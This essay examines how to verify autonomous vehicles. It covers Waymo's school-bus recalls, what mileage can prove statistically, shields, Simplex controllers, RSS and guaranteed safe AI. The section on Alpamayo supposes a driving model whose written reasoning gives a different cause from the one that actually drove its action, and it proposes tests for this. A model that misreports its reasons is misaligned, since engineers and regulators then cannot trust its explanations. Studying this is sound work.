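| Waymo | A learned module, supplied by two others | A separate layer that checks every trajectory |
| Tesla | One network, from sensor data to steering commands | Tools for inspecting and testing the network |
| Wayve | One network | A "safety expert sub-system" |
| NVIDIA | A learned model that also writes out its reasoning | A parallel classical safety system |
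| Mobileye | Separate planning models | Hand-written safety rules |

Most of these descriptions come from companies selling the designs they recommend, but the descriptions still share a pattern. Fisher and Dennis put the symbolic program at the top. Mobileye reverses this, using written rules for basic safety and learned models to interpret complicated scenes.

Mobileye's *CES 2025* separates a fast layer, which includes safety, from slower decisions that require reasoning about the whole scene but "don't affect safety". A school bus is hard to fit into that division because the road past it may be physically clear, yet a driver has to understand the scene to know that passing is dangerous.

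### The case against an isolated decision layer

The most serious objection is that the decision layer never receives some information useful for driving well. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. A programmer might represent a pedestrian by position and speed, while a learned representation might also include the positions of the head, arms and legs, which help distinguish someone about to step out from someone waiting for a friend.

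A Gwendolen programmer could add a percept for each such clue. But each percept would double the number of combinations AJPF may have to try, so adding them might make the agent a better driver but much harder to verify.

A fixed interface interferes with training too. qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, quotes Elluswamy's complaint that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. If hand-written rules separate perception from planning, training on a driving mistake can't automatically correct the part of the network that failed to notice something. The car in Tempe had a serious fault at such an interface. It discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's class changed.

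This objection is weaker against Waymo's design, which gives the planner the full learned representation and also provides readable objects. Engineers can state rules about the objects without limiting the planner to them, but a proof about those rules no longer covers the planner's choices.

Hand-written plans also miss situations that nobody foresaw. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. An agent with no plan for fires would drive past, while Waymo's scene-reading module can suggest another route. Elluswamy's example is an animal on the road that may intend to cross or stay where it is, which would be hard to write a rule for.

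But learned systems also have trouble with rare events. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argue that adding data and computing power is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They add in a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), that such systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal gains. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) likewise presents its structured design as a solution for 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rest to further research.

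The argument from experience is harder to dismiss. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. No vehicle controlled by a verified rational agent has a comparable record. Waymo's record supports learned decisions in general more than it supports using a single network, since Waymo uses separate modules and a check. Wayve's cars in London, which Uber passengers can book, still carry a safety driver, according to Futurum Group's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*.

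### What mileage can prove

In December 2025 Waymo claimed more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Its post gives neither the number of crashes nor a confidence interval, so it is unclear how much evidence supports the ratio.

Suppose robotaxis had 2 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. That is a 90% reduction, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 64% to 99%. With 20 crashes where 200 were expected, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. Both calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly and applies to the same kinds of road. A large reduction in serious crashes may therefore be well supported even if its exact size is not.

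Deaths are much rarer and need far more miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

e⁻ʳⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that its true death rate is below *r* per mile, a fleet has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death. A fleet whose true rate was *r* would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average, the distance is 275 million miles. Each death increases the distance required.

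| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

To show a death rate ten times lower than the human one, a fleet would need about 2.75 billion miles without a death.

In August 2026, Waymo's total was still 75 million miles short of the first threshold, 275 million miles. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that rate, Waymo would cover the remaining distance in about nine months. Its fleet has grown since October 2025, so it should reach the threshold by the middle of 2027, probably sooner.

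The calculation also assumes that the same software drives the whole distance, but Waymo changes its software often. One release with a serious fault was in wide use for about nine weeks in the autumn of 2025, or 18 million miles at two million miles a week. Software as deadly as an average human driver would have had an 82% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. A clean record from one release therefore provides almost no evidence of how deadly it is, and miles driven by earlier releases are good evidence only if the new software is no worse than the old.

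### Passing a stopped school bus

A school bus in the US flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end, and many other states have similar laws.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month and considered other such incidents likely, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

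Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was waiting for a bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and should move. Although the features were not new, they began to cause trouble only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the resulting violations and no collisions.

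This is the kind of fault that model checking is good at finding: two reasonable rules that conflict in a situation nobody had considered. In a Gwendolen agent, the engineer could write the requirement as

□ (B waiting_for_bus → (¬D proceed W B signals_off))

Once the agent believes it is waiting for a school bus, it does not proceed unless it believes the signals are off. The percepts would include one for being in the way, and AJPF's random world would generate it while the bus's lights were flashing, whether or not the real prediction software had ever done so. The check could therefore have exposed the conflict before the August release, although driving on real roads had not.

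That advantage depends on both rules being in a program AJPF can read, and on someone having written the property to check. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the features that keep its cars out of the way are hand-written or learned. It fixed the problem by stopping its cars from putting keeping out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November and said the software now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

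The violations continued. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as Austin officials had requested. Waymo had declined to suspend its service. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by January 2026, some after the recall.

At least one of them had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

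An agent that satisfied the formula above could have done the same, because it would have believed the signals were off. The mistake was in that belief, which came from a person. A stricter agent might refuse to move if its camera data conflicted with what the assistant told it, but someone would have to write that rule and decide when the car may finally go.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fix may have removed the original fault while other causes remained, and NHTSA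 has not reached a finding.

Three later recalls raise similar questions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that two recalls covered all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, after vehicles entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

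| Problem | What the car had detected or been told | Where the mistake lay |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | It was waiting for a bus and seemed to be in the way | Mainly the choice, after a change in prediction |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | The bus's signals were not active | The belief |
| Flooded lanes, recall of May 2026 | The lane might be impassable | Apparently the choice |
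| Police hand signals, recall of November 2026 | Not public | Unknown |

Waymo's validation layer is supposed to check trajectories against traffic laws, but its cars still broke those laws. The layer may have lacked a rule for some of the cases, or it may have relied on the same mistaken information as the planner. The public accounts don't show which.

The school-bus fault caused no crashes, so a crash rate would not have exposed it. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. Waymo could also be right that its cars are better than people at stopping for school buses, as five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. NHTSA still treated the behaviour as a defect, so a good average did not excuse Waymo from obeying a specific rule.

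Statistics can address a single rule if engineers count encounters instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at fewer than 1 school bus in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. A large fleet could collect these much sooner than it could drive 275 million miles. The test counts failures caused by mistakes in perception, which a proof about an agent leaves out. But engineers would have to repeat it after every relevant change to the software, and it covers only the situations they thought to test.

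### Are a model's written reasons real?

Alpamayo appears to give explicit reasons for its choices, as a rational agent must, without any hand-written plans. NVIDIA says the written reasoning of its newer Alpamayo 2 Super gives insight into why the model made a decision and can be used to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.

In a Gwendolen program, an agent can execute a plan only if its beliefs satisfy the plan's guard. Alpamayo 2 Super instead produces its reasoning and trajectory jointly, and the two can agree without one causing the other. For example, the model might slow down because of the brake lights of the car in front, but write that it is slowing for a pedestrian because the pedestrian is the most obvious thing to mention.

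Researchers could test this in two ways. If the model writes its reasoning first, they could replace "a pedestrian is stepping out" with "the road is clear" before it generates the trajectory. If the trajectory stays the same, the words probably had little influence. They could also remove the pedestrian from the video and leave everything else unchanged. If the car still slows down, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A single scene would be weak evidence, since the words might affect the trajectory in some situations but not others.

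The reasoning text could help engineers diagnose failures, as NVIDIA claims, even if it is only a rough guide to the cause. A rough guide wouldn't be enough for a regulator who wants to know that a car stays put *because* a bus's lights are flashing. A successful set of interventions wouldn't, on its own, guarantee the same link in a new scene either.

In the Austin incident, the car waited, sent a specific question, received a wrong answer and then moved. Because that exchange was explicit and came before the action, investigators could identify the false information the car had apparently relied on. The exchange gave them the kind of account that Fisher and Dennis want from an agent, though it wasn't a formal proof.

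### Which premises survive?

The original argument's first premise, that no model of the world is exact, holds for end-to-end driving too. Engineers still can't be certain what an action will do, and the simulations they now rely on are also models.

The second premise is that the decision-maker chooses among distinct options based on discrete beliefs. This is false of a network that turns video into a trajectory. AJPF can't enumerate the network's choices, and faster computers or AI-written proofs would not supply the missing list of beliefs. The premise can still be true of a separate component that reads discrete facts and accepts or rejects a trajectory.

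The comparison with a human pilot still holds, but in a changed form. The school-bus investigations confirm that people expect a machine to follow particular rules, however good its crash record is. But regulators judge what the car did on the road, even when it passed a bus because of a false belief.

The conclusion that engineers should prove the agent's choices correct also depended on an unstated assumption that a small program can make those choices well enough. For city driving, the evidence is against this. Companies that tried to divide driving into hand-engineered parts found that these parts missed important information and situations, and the learned systems that replaced them now carry passengers at a scale no symbolic driver has approached.

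The same evidence applies much less to a satellite or a Mars rover. Such a machine may face fewer kinds of decision, and its engineers can't collect 200 million miles of experience before they have to trust it. They are therefore still likely to do better relying on a proof that covers every combination of a few well-chosen percepts than on past performance.

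## Can a checked symbolic layer be placed around a learned policy?

A satellite can keep a hand-written agent, but a city car probably needs a learned driver. Engineers can still try to prove something about such a car. There are four main ways to do it:

| Arrangement | What chooses the action | What a proof can show |
|---|---|---|
| A verified agent calls learned skills | The agent | The agent calls a skill only when its beliefs allow it |
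| A checker accepts or replaces a learned policy's proposals | The policy, within limits | No action that the checker forbids reaches the machine |
| Engineers distil the policy into a readable program and verify that | The program | The program's choices satisfy a property in every modelled situation |
| Engineers verify the network directly | The network | Its outputs satisfy a property for every input in a stated range |

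The first arrangement is closest to Fisher and Dennis's design. A Gwendolen agent might decide when to pick up an object and leave the gripping to a trained network. AJPF can prove that the agent never starts to grip unless it believes a person's hand is out of the way, but it can't prove that the network grips well.

The agent therefore needs to notice when a skill has failed. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), propose giving it a "self model", a description of how each part should behave. If a sensor should send 20 updates a second but sends only 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. They admit that faults are often harder to detect when updates arrive on time but contain wrong data. A network that misreads a scene usually fails in this way.

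This arrangement works only if the important decisions can be separated from the skills, which has proved difficult in city driving. With the checker, the learned policy still makes the decisions.

### A simple controller in reserve

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program for sorting lists but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or changing any item. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

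A command to a machine is harder to check, because its effects come later. The *Simplex architecture* therefore checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well but is too complex to verify. It may contain neural networks.
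- The *baseline controller* is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe from any state in a "recoverable region".
- The *switching logic* hands control to the baseline controller whenever the machine is about to leave that region.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within limits the secondary controller can handle.

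The proof about the baseline controller is often the difficult part, and Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many designs assume what it should establish. Calculations of the recoverable region also tend to underestimate its size, so the machine switches to its slower controller more often than necessary. Maderbacher and colleagues' method tries to prove additional states safe as the machine encounters them. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller in advance and relies on runtime checks instead.

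### A shield on a small grid

A *shield* works on the same principle but blocks individual actions. Suppose a drone flies past a building on a grid, moving one column to the right at every step. The policy chooses whether the drone also goes up a row, stays level or goes down a row. A gust may then push it up one row, but never above row 5.

The building occupies three squares in column 4. A program constructs the shield by working backwards from these squares. It marks a square as dangerous if every available action could lead, with or without a gust, to the building or to a square already marked.

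| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Row 4 | safe | safe | safe | building |
| Row 3 | safe | safe | **dangerous** | building |
| Row 2 | safe | **dangerous** | **dangerous** | building |
| Row 1 | **dangerous** | **dangerous** | **dangerous** | safe |

From row 3 of column 3, going up leads to row 5 if there is a gust, but to the building if there isn't. Staying level or going down leads to the building either way, so the square is dangerous. Row 3 of column 2 is still safe, because going up leads to row 4 or 5 of column 3, and both are safe. The shield allows only going up from that square.

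The program solves a game in which the wind is the drone's opponent, and the safe squares form the game's *winning region*. From any safe square, at least one action keeps the drone in the region whatever the wind does. The shield blocks every action that could let the drone leave it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. On a nine-by-nine grid with walls and bombs, the shield took 2 seconds to build. The shielded learners never broke the safety rules and tended to learn faster.

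Another of their examples shows how far ahead a shield may have to plan. A tank holds 100 litres and gains up to 2 litres a second while its valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield keeps the valve closed when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100.

The method assumes the worst case, which can make it too strict. In the drone example, it rules out flying under the building along row 1, even if gusts are rare. If a gust has a 5% chance at each step, a drone that starts in row 1 and steers as well as possible has a 5% chance of hitting the building. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes shields that accept a limited risk. The drone could use this route if the limit were 5%, but not if it were 3%.

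But small risks accepted at each step can add up to a large one. If a shield repeatedly allows an action with a 10% chance of disaster, a policy that takes it four times has a 34% chance of disaster. The shield could track past risks, but then it may forbid actions that a safe policy would need. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that when some risk is allowed, no shield can in general both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unrestricted.

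### What a checker guarantees

The shield guarantees that the machine never receives a forbidden action, as long as the shield's model of the world is right. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model unavoidable and the main downside of their approach. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model with a single command, but it does this for simulated grid worlds by extracting rules that are already in software, which nobody can do for a real street.

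The guarantee also doesn't explain the policy's choices. If the drone goes up, the policy may have detected the building, it may always go up, or the shield may have replaced a choice that would have caused a crash. A record of replaced actions would identify the last case but wouldn't distinguish between the first two. The policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

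Enforcing safety does not ensure progress, since a delivery drone that circles forever in safe squares breaks no safety property. A shield can stop the drone from using so much battery that delivery becomes impossible, but forcing it to deliver is harder. No moment is clearly the right one to intervene, because the drone might have delivered the parcel by itself a minute later.

In his interview with MIRI, Fisher noted that some roboticists were adding a "monitor" or "governor" to assess actions before a robot took them. He suggested that this could be seen as an additional agent making high-level decisions about what to permit and what to block. On this view, engineers could write the governor in Gwendolen, treat the network's proposal as a percept, and use AJPF to prove

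□ (D pass → B permitted)

The governor passes a proposal from the learned policy only if it believes the proposal is permitted. A governor that blocks every proposal also satisfies the formula for this requirement. The approach keeps much of the original method, but the proof now covers the governor's decision about a choice the policy made.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, aims for a car that never *causes* a collision. Nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in one, because other drivers can always hit it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five principles of careful driving. A car should not run into the vehicle ahead, force its way into a lane or insist on its right of way. It should be cautious where it can't see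 far, and it should prevent any crash it can without causing another.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each formal RSS rule as a condition paired with a *proper response*. The car can check the condition immediately from current positions and speeds. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds.

For two cars in one lane, the condition is a minimum gap, given by a formula equivalent to the one Loos and colleagues proved for cruise control. The proper response is for the rear car, after its response time, to brake at least as hard as the formula assumes, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves in KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, that cars following this model in a lane do not collide.

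Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, up to 2 m/s² for acceleration during that time, and braking at 4 m/s² for the rear car and up to 8 m/s² for the front car. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the minimum gap is then about 70 metres. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s², the minimum would be 81 metres, so a rear car that kept a gap of 70 could hit the front car. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the minimum to 126 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, because cautious assumptions cover more emergencies but can prevent traffic from flowing normally.

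Others have noticed the same trade-off. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, points out that the rule guarantees nothing about its effect on traffic flow. The distance rule also does not require a car to make any progress.

RSS does not depend on how the car chooses its path, so it can check a neural network's proposals. It still requires information about where other road users are and where they are going. In Tempe, the software kept predicting that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so a distance check based on those predictions could have failed too.

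### When a learned model supplies the facts

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that gets its facts from a vision-language model, which interprets images and writes text. An existing end-to-end driving planner, left unchanged, proposed 32 paths. The vision-language model listed facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the next required stop. Five fixed rules then removed any path that conflicted with those facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light.

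On a difficult set of simulated scenes, the rules raised the driving score by 2.4 points. To test whether the facts were responsible, the researchers ran a control that changed the paths in the same scenes without using any facts. The score with the rules was 2.0 points higher than with this control, a difference that could have been chance. When the rules used exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was 3.6 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

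Perception again seems to be the weak point. On real images, the second model missed about a third of red lights, and it missed the need to stop in one in five scenes that required it. Adding a simpler version of the check to a stronger planner raised its score by 0.3 points on the difficult scenes but lowered it by 2.0 on ordinary ones.

Even with perfect facts, this checker doesn't provide a shield's guarantee, because the car follows the planner's original choice if all 32 paths break a rule. A strict checker would need a fallback for that case, such as a verified emergency stop. The benefit Jain and colleagues establish is that an engineer can trace every intervention to a stated fact. They also trained two components to read the same facts and found no detectable improvement from either.

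### Turning the policy into a readable program

Engineers can train a simpler program to imitate a network and use that program to choose actions, instead of guarding the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) with a method called VIPER, which produces a *decision tree*, a series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?" that ends in an action.

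A tree trained only on the network's recorded choices can make a small mistake that leads to a situation the network never encountered, where the tree has no example to follow. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the action the network would take in each situation the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the enlarged set of examples. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

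The researchers proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. The proofs apply only to the trees, so the machine has to run the tree rather than the network.

The trees had convenient inputs, such as the positions of the ball and paddle. For a street scene, a tree that tested individual pixels would be unreadable, and one that tested whether a pedestrian was waiting to cross would need another network to determine that. Distillation therefore suits policies whose inputs are already a short list of meaningful quantities. Even then, a tree gives the conditions for an action but not the goals and intentions that a rational agent records.

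### Proving things about the network itself

The standard example of direct verification is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance between the aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

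Each network has 300 internal units in six layers. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If an engineer fixes which of these two cases applies to every unit, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, which are easy to analyse. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method, *Reluplex*, that considers the two cases separately only when it has to. (Its name refers to the simplex method for linear equations and inequalities, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture.)

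They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. Earlier exact methods had handled networks about a tenth as large.

These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. In 2022 Bak and Tran examined whole encounters, in which the aircraft turns, receives new advice and turns again. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight. A network can therefore satisfy sensible rules for each decision and still fail to prevent collisions. A Gwendolen agent can likewise fail at its purpose if the properties checked omit something important.

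Current tools can prove or disprove most of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds, and can check some image networks with millions of parameters. For image networks, they usually prove that small changes to one picture won't change the network's answer. Alpamayo 1, with 10 billion parameters, is more than a thousand times larger than those networks, and there appears to be no published proof about the driving decisions of a model that size. Faster tools would help with the size, but they wouldn't supply the missing formal definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

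### Language models and BDI agents

A language model can write a rational agent's program before the machine is in use, or propose new plans while it runs.

The first is easy to combine with verification, because AJPF checks the code in the same way whoever wrote it. Suppose a language model writes this plan for the cruise control:

```
+! at_speed_limit [achieve] :
    { ~B driver_brakes }
    <- perf(accelerate), wait;
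```

The guard doesn't require the agent to believe that the distance is safe. AJPF would find a run in which the car accelerates without that belief, and the language model could use the counterexample to correct the plan. The Liverpool agents are short compared with the programs current models can write, so a person would mainly need to get the properties right. If the language model also wrote the properties, the same misunderstanding could appear in both the program and the properties.

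Plans proposed during operation are harder to handle, because each new plan can interact with all the old ones. AJPF took more than an hour for some satellite checks, far too long for a car that needs a plan immediately. A governor could check each action instead, but this would give the weaker guarantee. Luckcuck and colleagues expect their explainable robot design to work with newly learned plans as long as the agent and the component that explains its actions can both read them, but being readable wouldn't make the plans correct.

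*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, cites work that uses a language model to generate plans for abstract goals. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two systems that combine language models with BDI agents. ChatBDI connects a language model to Jason, an established BDI language. In NatBDI, developers write plans in restricted English, and a trained model predicts whether the agent's beliefs, also in English, imply a plan's guard.

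NatBDI makes plans easier to read but changes what a proof about them would mean. Suppose a guard requires "the road is clear" and the agent believes "no vehicles are visible". In Gwendolen, that belief satisfies the guard only if a programmer has written a rule linking the two. In NatBDI, the trained model determines whether the belief satisfies the guard, and its output might be yes even in fog. A proof that the agent respects its guards would then depend on how the model interprets English as well as on perception.

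Logic can also produce plans without a language model. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses a logic that can express what an agent can achieve whatever others do, much as a shield's program works out which squares are safe whatever the wind does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examines whether agents that rely on language models plan as claimed. No published work appears to combine a modern language model, a Gwendolen agent and an AJPF proof on a working vehicle.

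### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from particular machines to advanced AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
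- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The shielded drone has all three on a small scale: the grid and its gusts, the rule against hitting the building, and the program that works backwards.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea. Under the original plan, advanced AI would help experts build the world model and then produce solutions with proofs for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. By late 2025, ARIA appeared to be shifting its emphasis from training its own AI systems to mathematical tools for stating and checking guarantees.

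That shift would make sense, because the verifier has become the easiest of the three components to supply. In Anthropic's project on software libraries, Claude wrote the proofs. The world model was a description of a processor, and the specification was essentially that programs don't crash. Both were available because engineers had designed the processor and everyone agrees that programs shouldn't crash.

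Critics object that nothing comparable exists for the world at large. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about symbols does not by itself guarantee anything about the physical world, and that most serious AI threats are too complex to model with the necessary precision. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a model of the human body that nobody has. The specification is just as difficult, because "harm no one" isn't a set of squares on a grid, and an AI that persuades or advises people can do harm through what they then decide to do.

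Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can include uncertainty, or allow more behaviour than is possible, as the random world in AJPF does. The specification can rule out particular disasters without defining everything people value. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup if the two diverge, as in the Simplex architecture.

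This reply is convincing for an AI that controls a power grid, where engineers know the equations and can measure whether the power stays on. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, because a model broad enough to include every way people might react to the assistant's advice would probably rule out nearly all advice, and there is no obvious backup once someone has acted on it.
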